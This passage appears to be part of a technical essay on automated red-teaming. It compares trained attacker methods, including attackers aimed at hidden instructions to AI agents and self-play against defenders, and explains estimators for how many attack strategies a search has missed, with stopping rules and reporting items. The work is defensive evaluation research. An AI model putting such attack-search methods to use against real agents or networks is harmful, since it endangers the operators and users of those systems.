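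The methods are hard to rank because Stable-GFlowNet's 134 groups, PIPETTE's score of 0.60 and the 99.7 percent for Active Attacks measure different things on different targets. Stable-GFlowNet and Active Attacks each did much better than an ordinary GFlowNet. Stable-GFlowNet changes the learning rule and Active Attacks changes the target, so there is no obvious reason not to combine them. PIPETTE has the most relevant evidence because it is the only one built for hidden instructions to agents, but its evidence about variety is the most indirect.

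### Self-play

In self-play, the attacker and the defender learn at the same time, so each keeps facing a better opponent. One argument for self-play is that an attacker trained alone can come to rely on very few tactics. In one experiment, such an attacker used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks. A defender that learns to stop that tactic should make it less rewarding and push the attacker towards others.

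The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Tava cites a 2025 study of self-play that reported varied attacks, and a 2026 study in which variety fell as the two models trained together. Tava's own runs agree with the second study. In run 1, 79 percent of the attacker's successes fell into one family even though its defender was learning throughout, close to the 86.3 percent for the attacker trained alone. The two percentages use different lists of tactics, so they can't be compared closely, but run 1 shows that attacks can still concentrate heavily when the two models train together.

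A defender has to learn fast enough to make the attacker's favourite tactic fail. In Tava's follow-up, attacks that resembled earlier successes kept nearly all of their advantage after each defender update. A more thoroughly trained defender might have reduced that advantage more. An attacker may also forget tactics that the defender can stop, as in hide-and-seek, so the developer should save attacks from every stage.

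### GPT-Red

Companies also use trained attackers on their own products. He and colleagues describe combining automated red-teaming with training on the results as common practice. One of their examples is OpenAI's 2025 work on protecting its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, against hidden instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI presented its automated red-teaming system, GPT-Red.

OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how broad GPT-Red's search is. It would help to know how often a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks still fails against independently developed attackers and, of the weaknesses human testers had already found, how many GPT-Red also found without being told about them. These figures would be more informative than a success rate or a count of successful attacks, neither of which would show breadth. PISmith, for example, broke more than two thirds of its training tasks on Qwen3-4B and still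 left its defender open to other attacks.

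## Estimating what the search has missed

A search that has found twelve strategies may have found nearly all of them or only a tenth, and for most targets nobody has a complete list to compare with. Ecologists have the same problem when they count the species in a forest. They use how often they saw the rare species to estimate how many they missed, and software testers have borrowed their formulas.

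### Kinds seen once or twice

Suppose a search has produced 100 successful attacks, and a behaviour descriptor sorts them into 12 kinds. Five kinds appeared once, three appeared twice, and the other four account for 89 successes. Let n be the number of successes, S the number of kinds seen, f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success is of a new kind is

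f₁ / n = 5/100 = 5 percent.

To see why, suppose one of the 100 successes is removed at random. Its kind is missing from the other 99 only if it was the sole example, which is true of five of the 100. The chance that the next success will be of a new kind should therefore be about 5%.

Chao1 estimates how many kinds exist:

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 12 + 25/6, or about 16.

If the rare kinds are all equally easy to find, f₁²/(2f₂) is roughly the number still unseen. If some are harder to find, more remain unseen, so it is safer to read the result as "at least 16". When f₂ is zero, the added term becomes f₁(f₁ − 1)/2.

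The search has therefore found at most about three quarters of the kinds, although the missing ones make up only about 5 percent of what it produces. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, also gives a formula for how many new kinds to expect from further sampling. If f₀ is the estimated number unseen, m more successes should reveal

f₀ · [ 1 − ( 1 − f₁ / (n·f₀ + f₁) )^m ]

of them. Another 100 successes would reveal about three of the missing four. The usual advice is not to forecast beyond twice the present sample. An older forecast, Good-Toulmin, also becomes unstable beyond that point, according to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026).

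All these formulas assume that the successes are independent, that each kind keeps the same chance of appearing throughout, and that every success belongs to exactly one kind. Even then, 100 successes are few. Böhme cites a proof that Good-Turing's mean squared error is below 1/n, which allows a typical error of up to 10 percentage points here, twice the estimate itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that holds for any set of probabilities: with 95 percent confidence, the true chance is within

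1/n + 2.42 · √(ln 80 / n)

of the estimate. That is 52 percentage points for 100 successes and 5 for 10,000. Chao1 is just as fragile. If only one kind had appeared twice instead of three, it would give 24.5 instead of 16.

The estimates also depend on the descriptor. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied both formulas to language model samples, grouped by how many words they shared. With a strict rule for similarity, nearly every sample counted as a separate kind, and the estimated chance of finding a new kind stayed near 100 percent however many samples the researchers drew. With a looser rule, the same data gave estimated totals of about 191 kinds for one task and 550 for another. Similarly, a tester who counts every reordering of an attack as new will conclude that the search has missed nearly all of the attacks.

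### Use in software testing

Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. The fuzzer takes the place of the ecologist, and a kind might be a path through the program's code. In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week. The second estimated total below is calculated from the counts he reports.

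| Time | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | not given | not given | 5,408 |

The estimates were more useful than the fuzzer's own display, which showed the time since the last new path. The discovery rate implied by that time could change by a factor of ten thousand from one moment to the next. But the fuzzer later found nearly 200 more paths than the total estimated at 24 hours, so that estimate was certainly too low. The total estimated at 12 hours was probably too high.

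One likely reason is that AFL's sampling probabilities change as it runs. It keeps inputs that reached new paths and varies them, which raises the chance of reaching neighbouring paths. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias. In the same library, a forecast made after ten minutes was that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7 percent of program statements five minutes later. It had actually reached 83.3 percent by then, because it had suddenly got into a new part of the program. A policy in training is a more extreme case, because the purpose of training is to change the probabilities.

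Another difficulty is that one run can belong to several kinds at once, as when a tester counts techniques and one attack uses four. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth run of a program enters a long stretch of code that no earlier run had reached. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f₁/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen once. There are three, so the estimate is 3 percent. On eight real programs, this version's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

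### Twenty hockey runs and no sign of anything missing

The baseline in the hockey study by Fuchs and colleagues satisfies the assumptions well because its 20 agents trained independently. Nine learned the snapshot and 11 the backhand. Since no strategy appeared only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new one is zero, and the Chao1 estimate of the total is two. Yet RAID found 19 strategies with the same training algorithm by excluding those already found.

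The Good-Turing estimate of zero was somewhat optimistic even as a forecast for the baseline. If 14 percent of runs led to some third strategy, twenty runs would still miss it about one time in twenty. But the main problem is that Good-Turing estimates only what another run of the same kind would find. Another baseline run probably would find the snapshot or the backhand, and the baseline had almost no chance of settling on the game's other strategies. Böhme compares the problem to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh, and says explicitly that his claims hold only for the inputs a given fuzzer can generate.

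This matters more for attacks than for accidents. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies f₁/n to reports from people trying out unreleased software. Each report is a draw from the population of users, so a result of 1 percent means that about one user in a hundred will meet an unknown fault. That is a sensible basis for releasing a word processor. Now suppose that 99 in 100 training runs on the office network end with the file-server route and one ends with the administrator route. Before anyone has seen the administrator route, the chance that the next run finds it is 1 percent. That figure does not measure the risk of an attack, because once the office closes the file-server route, an attacker who trains again will use the administrator route nearly every time.

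(Their "upper bound" is also an upper bound only on average. In their own simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate was below the true value in 47 percent of samples.)

For a method that trains one policy at a time, each training run counts as one independent draw, because goals by one trained agent mostly repeat the strategy it has settled on. If each of the 20 baseline agents played until it had scored 100 goals, there would be 2,000 successes instead of 20. The estimate would look more precise, but the extra successes would add no information about what other agents might find.

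### Exclusion and the counts

These formulas don't work for a search that excludes known strategies, because it is designed never to find the same one twice. Each of the 19 hockey strategies appeared exactly once, so Good-Turing would give the next success a 100 percent chance of being new, which is true by construction. Chao1 would estimate 19 + 19 × 18/2 = 190 strategies in total. Neither estimate takes into account that the last ten iterations produced only three strategies.

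Archives have a milder form of the problem. An archive that keeps only the best solution in each cell discards the counts, though a program could record every candidate that lands in an occupied cell. But new candidates are variations of stored ones, so the chance of landing in each cell changes as the archive grows. The formulas suit independent restarts and trained attackers with fixed weights, such as a language model that writes a thousand messages after training.

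### The overlap of two searches

With two independent searches, one can estimate the total from how much their results overlap. Suppose search A finds 12 kinds, search B finds 10, and 8 are in both lists. B found 8 of A's 12, or two thirds. If B is no better at finding A's kinds than any others, it has found about two thirds of everything, and the total is about 15. In general,

N = a · b / m,

where a and b are the numbers found and m is the number in common. Ecologists do this by marking animals, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the overlap between independent inspectors to estimate how many faults a program contains.

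The formula can be applied to an exclusion search because it needs only lists of kinds, but the hockey runs suggest that its estimate will be too low. Fuchs and colleagues report that most of the strategies from their two runs resemble each other. If at least six of the first ten match, the formula gives at most 10 × 10/6, or about 17, but one of the runs went on to find 19. Both runs presumably found the easiest strategies first, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. Two searchers of the same design miss the same strategies, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. Searchers of different designs give a better estimate, but it will still leave out strategies that are hard for both.

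### Checks from outside the search

More informative tests use strategies that came from somewhere else.

The most direct method is to plant known weaknesses and count how many the search finds. Suppose someone adds 20 weaknesses to the office simulator and the search finds 15, or 75 percent. If natural weaknesses are equally hard to find, the 12 natural kinds it found suggest a total of about 16. This estimate is very uncertain, because finding 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere from 51 to 91 percent, which would put the total between 13 and about 24. Even finding all of ten planted weaknesses is compatible with a true rate as low as 74 percent.

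The planted weaknesses should vary in length and location, and someone who doesn't know how the search works should choose them, or they will tend to be the kind it finds easily. They should also go into a separate copy of the simulator, because the agent could spend all its training on a planted shortcut to the payroll server and miss the natural routes. Weaknesses that human testers have already found can be used instead of planted ones, but the tester has to record how many there were, and the hockey study doesn't report that number.

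The search can be tested on a small version of the target, where every route can be found from an attack graph or by brute force. With 20 actions and attacks of up to five steps, there are about 3.4 million sequences, which take less than an hour to try at a thousand per second. If the search misses a third of the routes there, it will hardly do better on the full network. A good result is weaker evidence because the small network is easier, but repeating the test at two or three sizes would show whether the share of routes found falls as the network grows. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check on the estimators. The experiments will use generated programs in which every part is reachable, so the right answer is known, and will also compare a guided fuzzer with a purely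 random one. The plan was published before the experiments were run, so there are no results yet.

Running a different kind of searcher on the full target is worthwhile even without any formula, because every strategy it finds that the main search missed is a proven gap. A random searcher, a person, or an agent with a different descriptor may do worse overall and still find something new.

When the search is meant to train a defender, the most relevant check is to test that defender on attacks that had no part in the search. This is how He and colleagues noticed that an attacker with more successes can produce a weaker defender. The held-out attacks must differ in kind from the training attacks. If a tester sets aside a random tenth of the attacks found, most will have near copies in the training set, and the defender will look much safer than it is.

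Finally, a plot of distinct strategies against computing time shows whether the search is still finding new ones. It should include several seeds, since a single curve can be flat for a long time and then jump, as AFL's did. A flat curve shows only that this search method has stopped finding new strategies. The hockey baseline's curve would have been flat once it had found both patterns.

### When to stop

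A simple rule is to stop after a few failures in a row. In the long hockey run, iteration 22 found a qualifying strategy after two consecutive failures, and iterations 26 and 30 each found one after three. Stopping after two consecutive failures would have missed all three strategies, and stopping after three would have missed the last two. The researchers ended the search by hand immediately after the success at iteration 30.

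Fuzzing researchers have instead considered stopping when the rate of discovery falls below a threshold. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, who study how to predict that rate, give the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes. Attanayake and colleagues set out to test another proposal, which is to wait until f₁ has fallen to f₂ before trusting an estimate of the total. If all kinds are equally common, this happens after about two draws per kind, when 14 percent of the kinds are still undiscovered.

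Any stopping rule that relies on repeatedly checking an estimate has a statistical flaw. Someone who computes f₁/n after every success and stops the first time it drops below 5 percent will tend to stop when it is low by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for tests in which an AI agent carries out ordinary tasks. It seems to be the recent use of species counting closest to red-teaming, although it doesn't involve training an attacker.

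Their method resembles a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is already below some limit u. In its simplest form, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and after each test multiplies it by

1 + λ·(u − Z),

where Z is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is at or above u, the bets lose money or break even on average, so the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 in that period. The tester can therefore look after every test and stop when it does.

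With u at 10 percent and λ at 0.5, each test without a new kind multiplies the stake by 1.05, and each new kind multiplies it by 0.55. After the 100 successes above, which included 12 new kinds, the stake is about 0.06. The tester would need another 121 successes in a row without a new kind before stopping, even though the Good-Turing estimate is already 5 percent. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so early discoveries have less effect. On a collection of real sessions with coding agents, with failures sorted by a language model into 538 kinds, the full method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to confirm that the chance of a new kind was below 10 percent.

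The guarantee covers a fixed source of tasks. Li, Hays and colleagues extend it to a source that changes during testing, provided that the tester knows the ratio of each task's new probability to its old one and that this ratio is bounded. For an attacker in training, the ratio multiplies over the steps of an attack, so a 10 percent difference at each of 100 steps becomes a factor of nearly 14,000. Running a fixed policy in a tenth of all episodes would keep the ratio below ten, but the guarantee would then apply to what the fixed policy finds. Li, Hays and colleagues also point out that the method ignores severity, so a very rare failure adds almost nothing to the estimate even if it does enormous damage.

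For an attack search, a workable rule has to combine a limit on cost with a check from outside:

1. Before starting, fix the descriptor, the total budget and the number of hours C that one more strategy is worth. Set aside some planted weaknesses for the end.
2. Run the main search until 3C hours have passed without a new strategy. If strategies were still arriving once every C hours on average, a given stretch of that length would be empty only 5 percent of the time.
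3. Run a different kind of searcher under the same rule. If it finds a strategy that the main search missed, change the main search and go back to step 2.
4. Test the search on the planted weaknesses. If it recovers fewer than a share chosen in advance, improve it and test it again on new ones.

The late hockey run found a strategy about every six hours, so a studio willing to spend ten hours on one more would keep going until 30 hours had passed without a find. If the budget runs out first, the search stops for lack of money rather than because of its coverage.

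### What to report

A claim like "the search covered 90 percent of attacks" means little unless the reader knows what the 90 percent is a share of. A coverage report should include at least the following.

| Item | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The version of the target and the actions available to the agent | Strategies outside the action space can't appear in any estimate |
| The descriptor, with any cut-off for similarity | It determines the number of kinds |
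| Training runs, seeds, computing time and failed runs | They show how hard the search tried |
| How many kinds appeared once, twice and more often, and what counted as a draw | Readers can calculate the estimates and judge the assumptions |
| Planted or previously known weaknesses, both recovered and missed | A recovery rate needs a total |
| Strategies that only another searcher found | They are proven gaps |
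| A defender's results on held-out kinds of attack, if there is a defender | They show whether the variety was useful |
| How serious each strategy is, and whether it worked outside the simulator | The counts treat all kinds alike |
| The stopping rule and the actual reason for stopping | A search that ran out of money may still have been productive |

The summary for the office might read: "In 40 training runs and 300 hours, the search found 12 kinds of attack, distinguished by the technique used on each machine. It found 15 of 20 planted weaknesses. A second searcher found two more kinds of attack. We stopped because the budget ran out, four hours after the main search last found a new kind."
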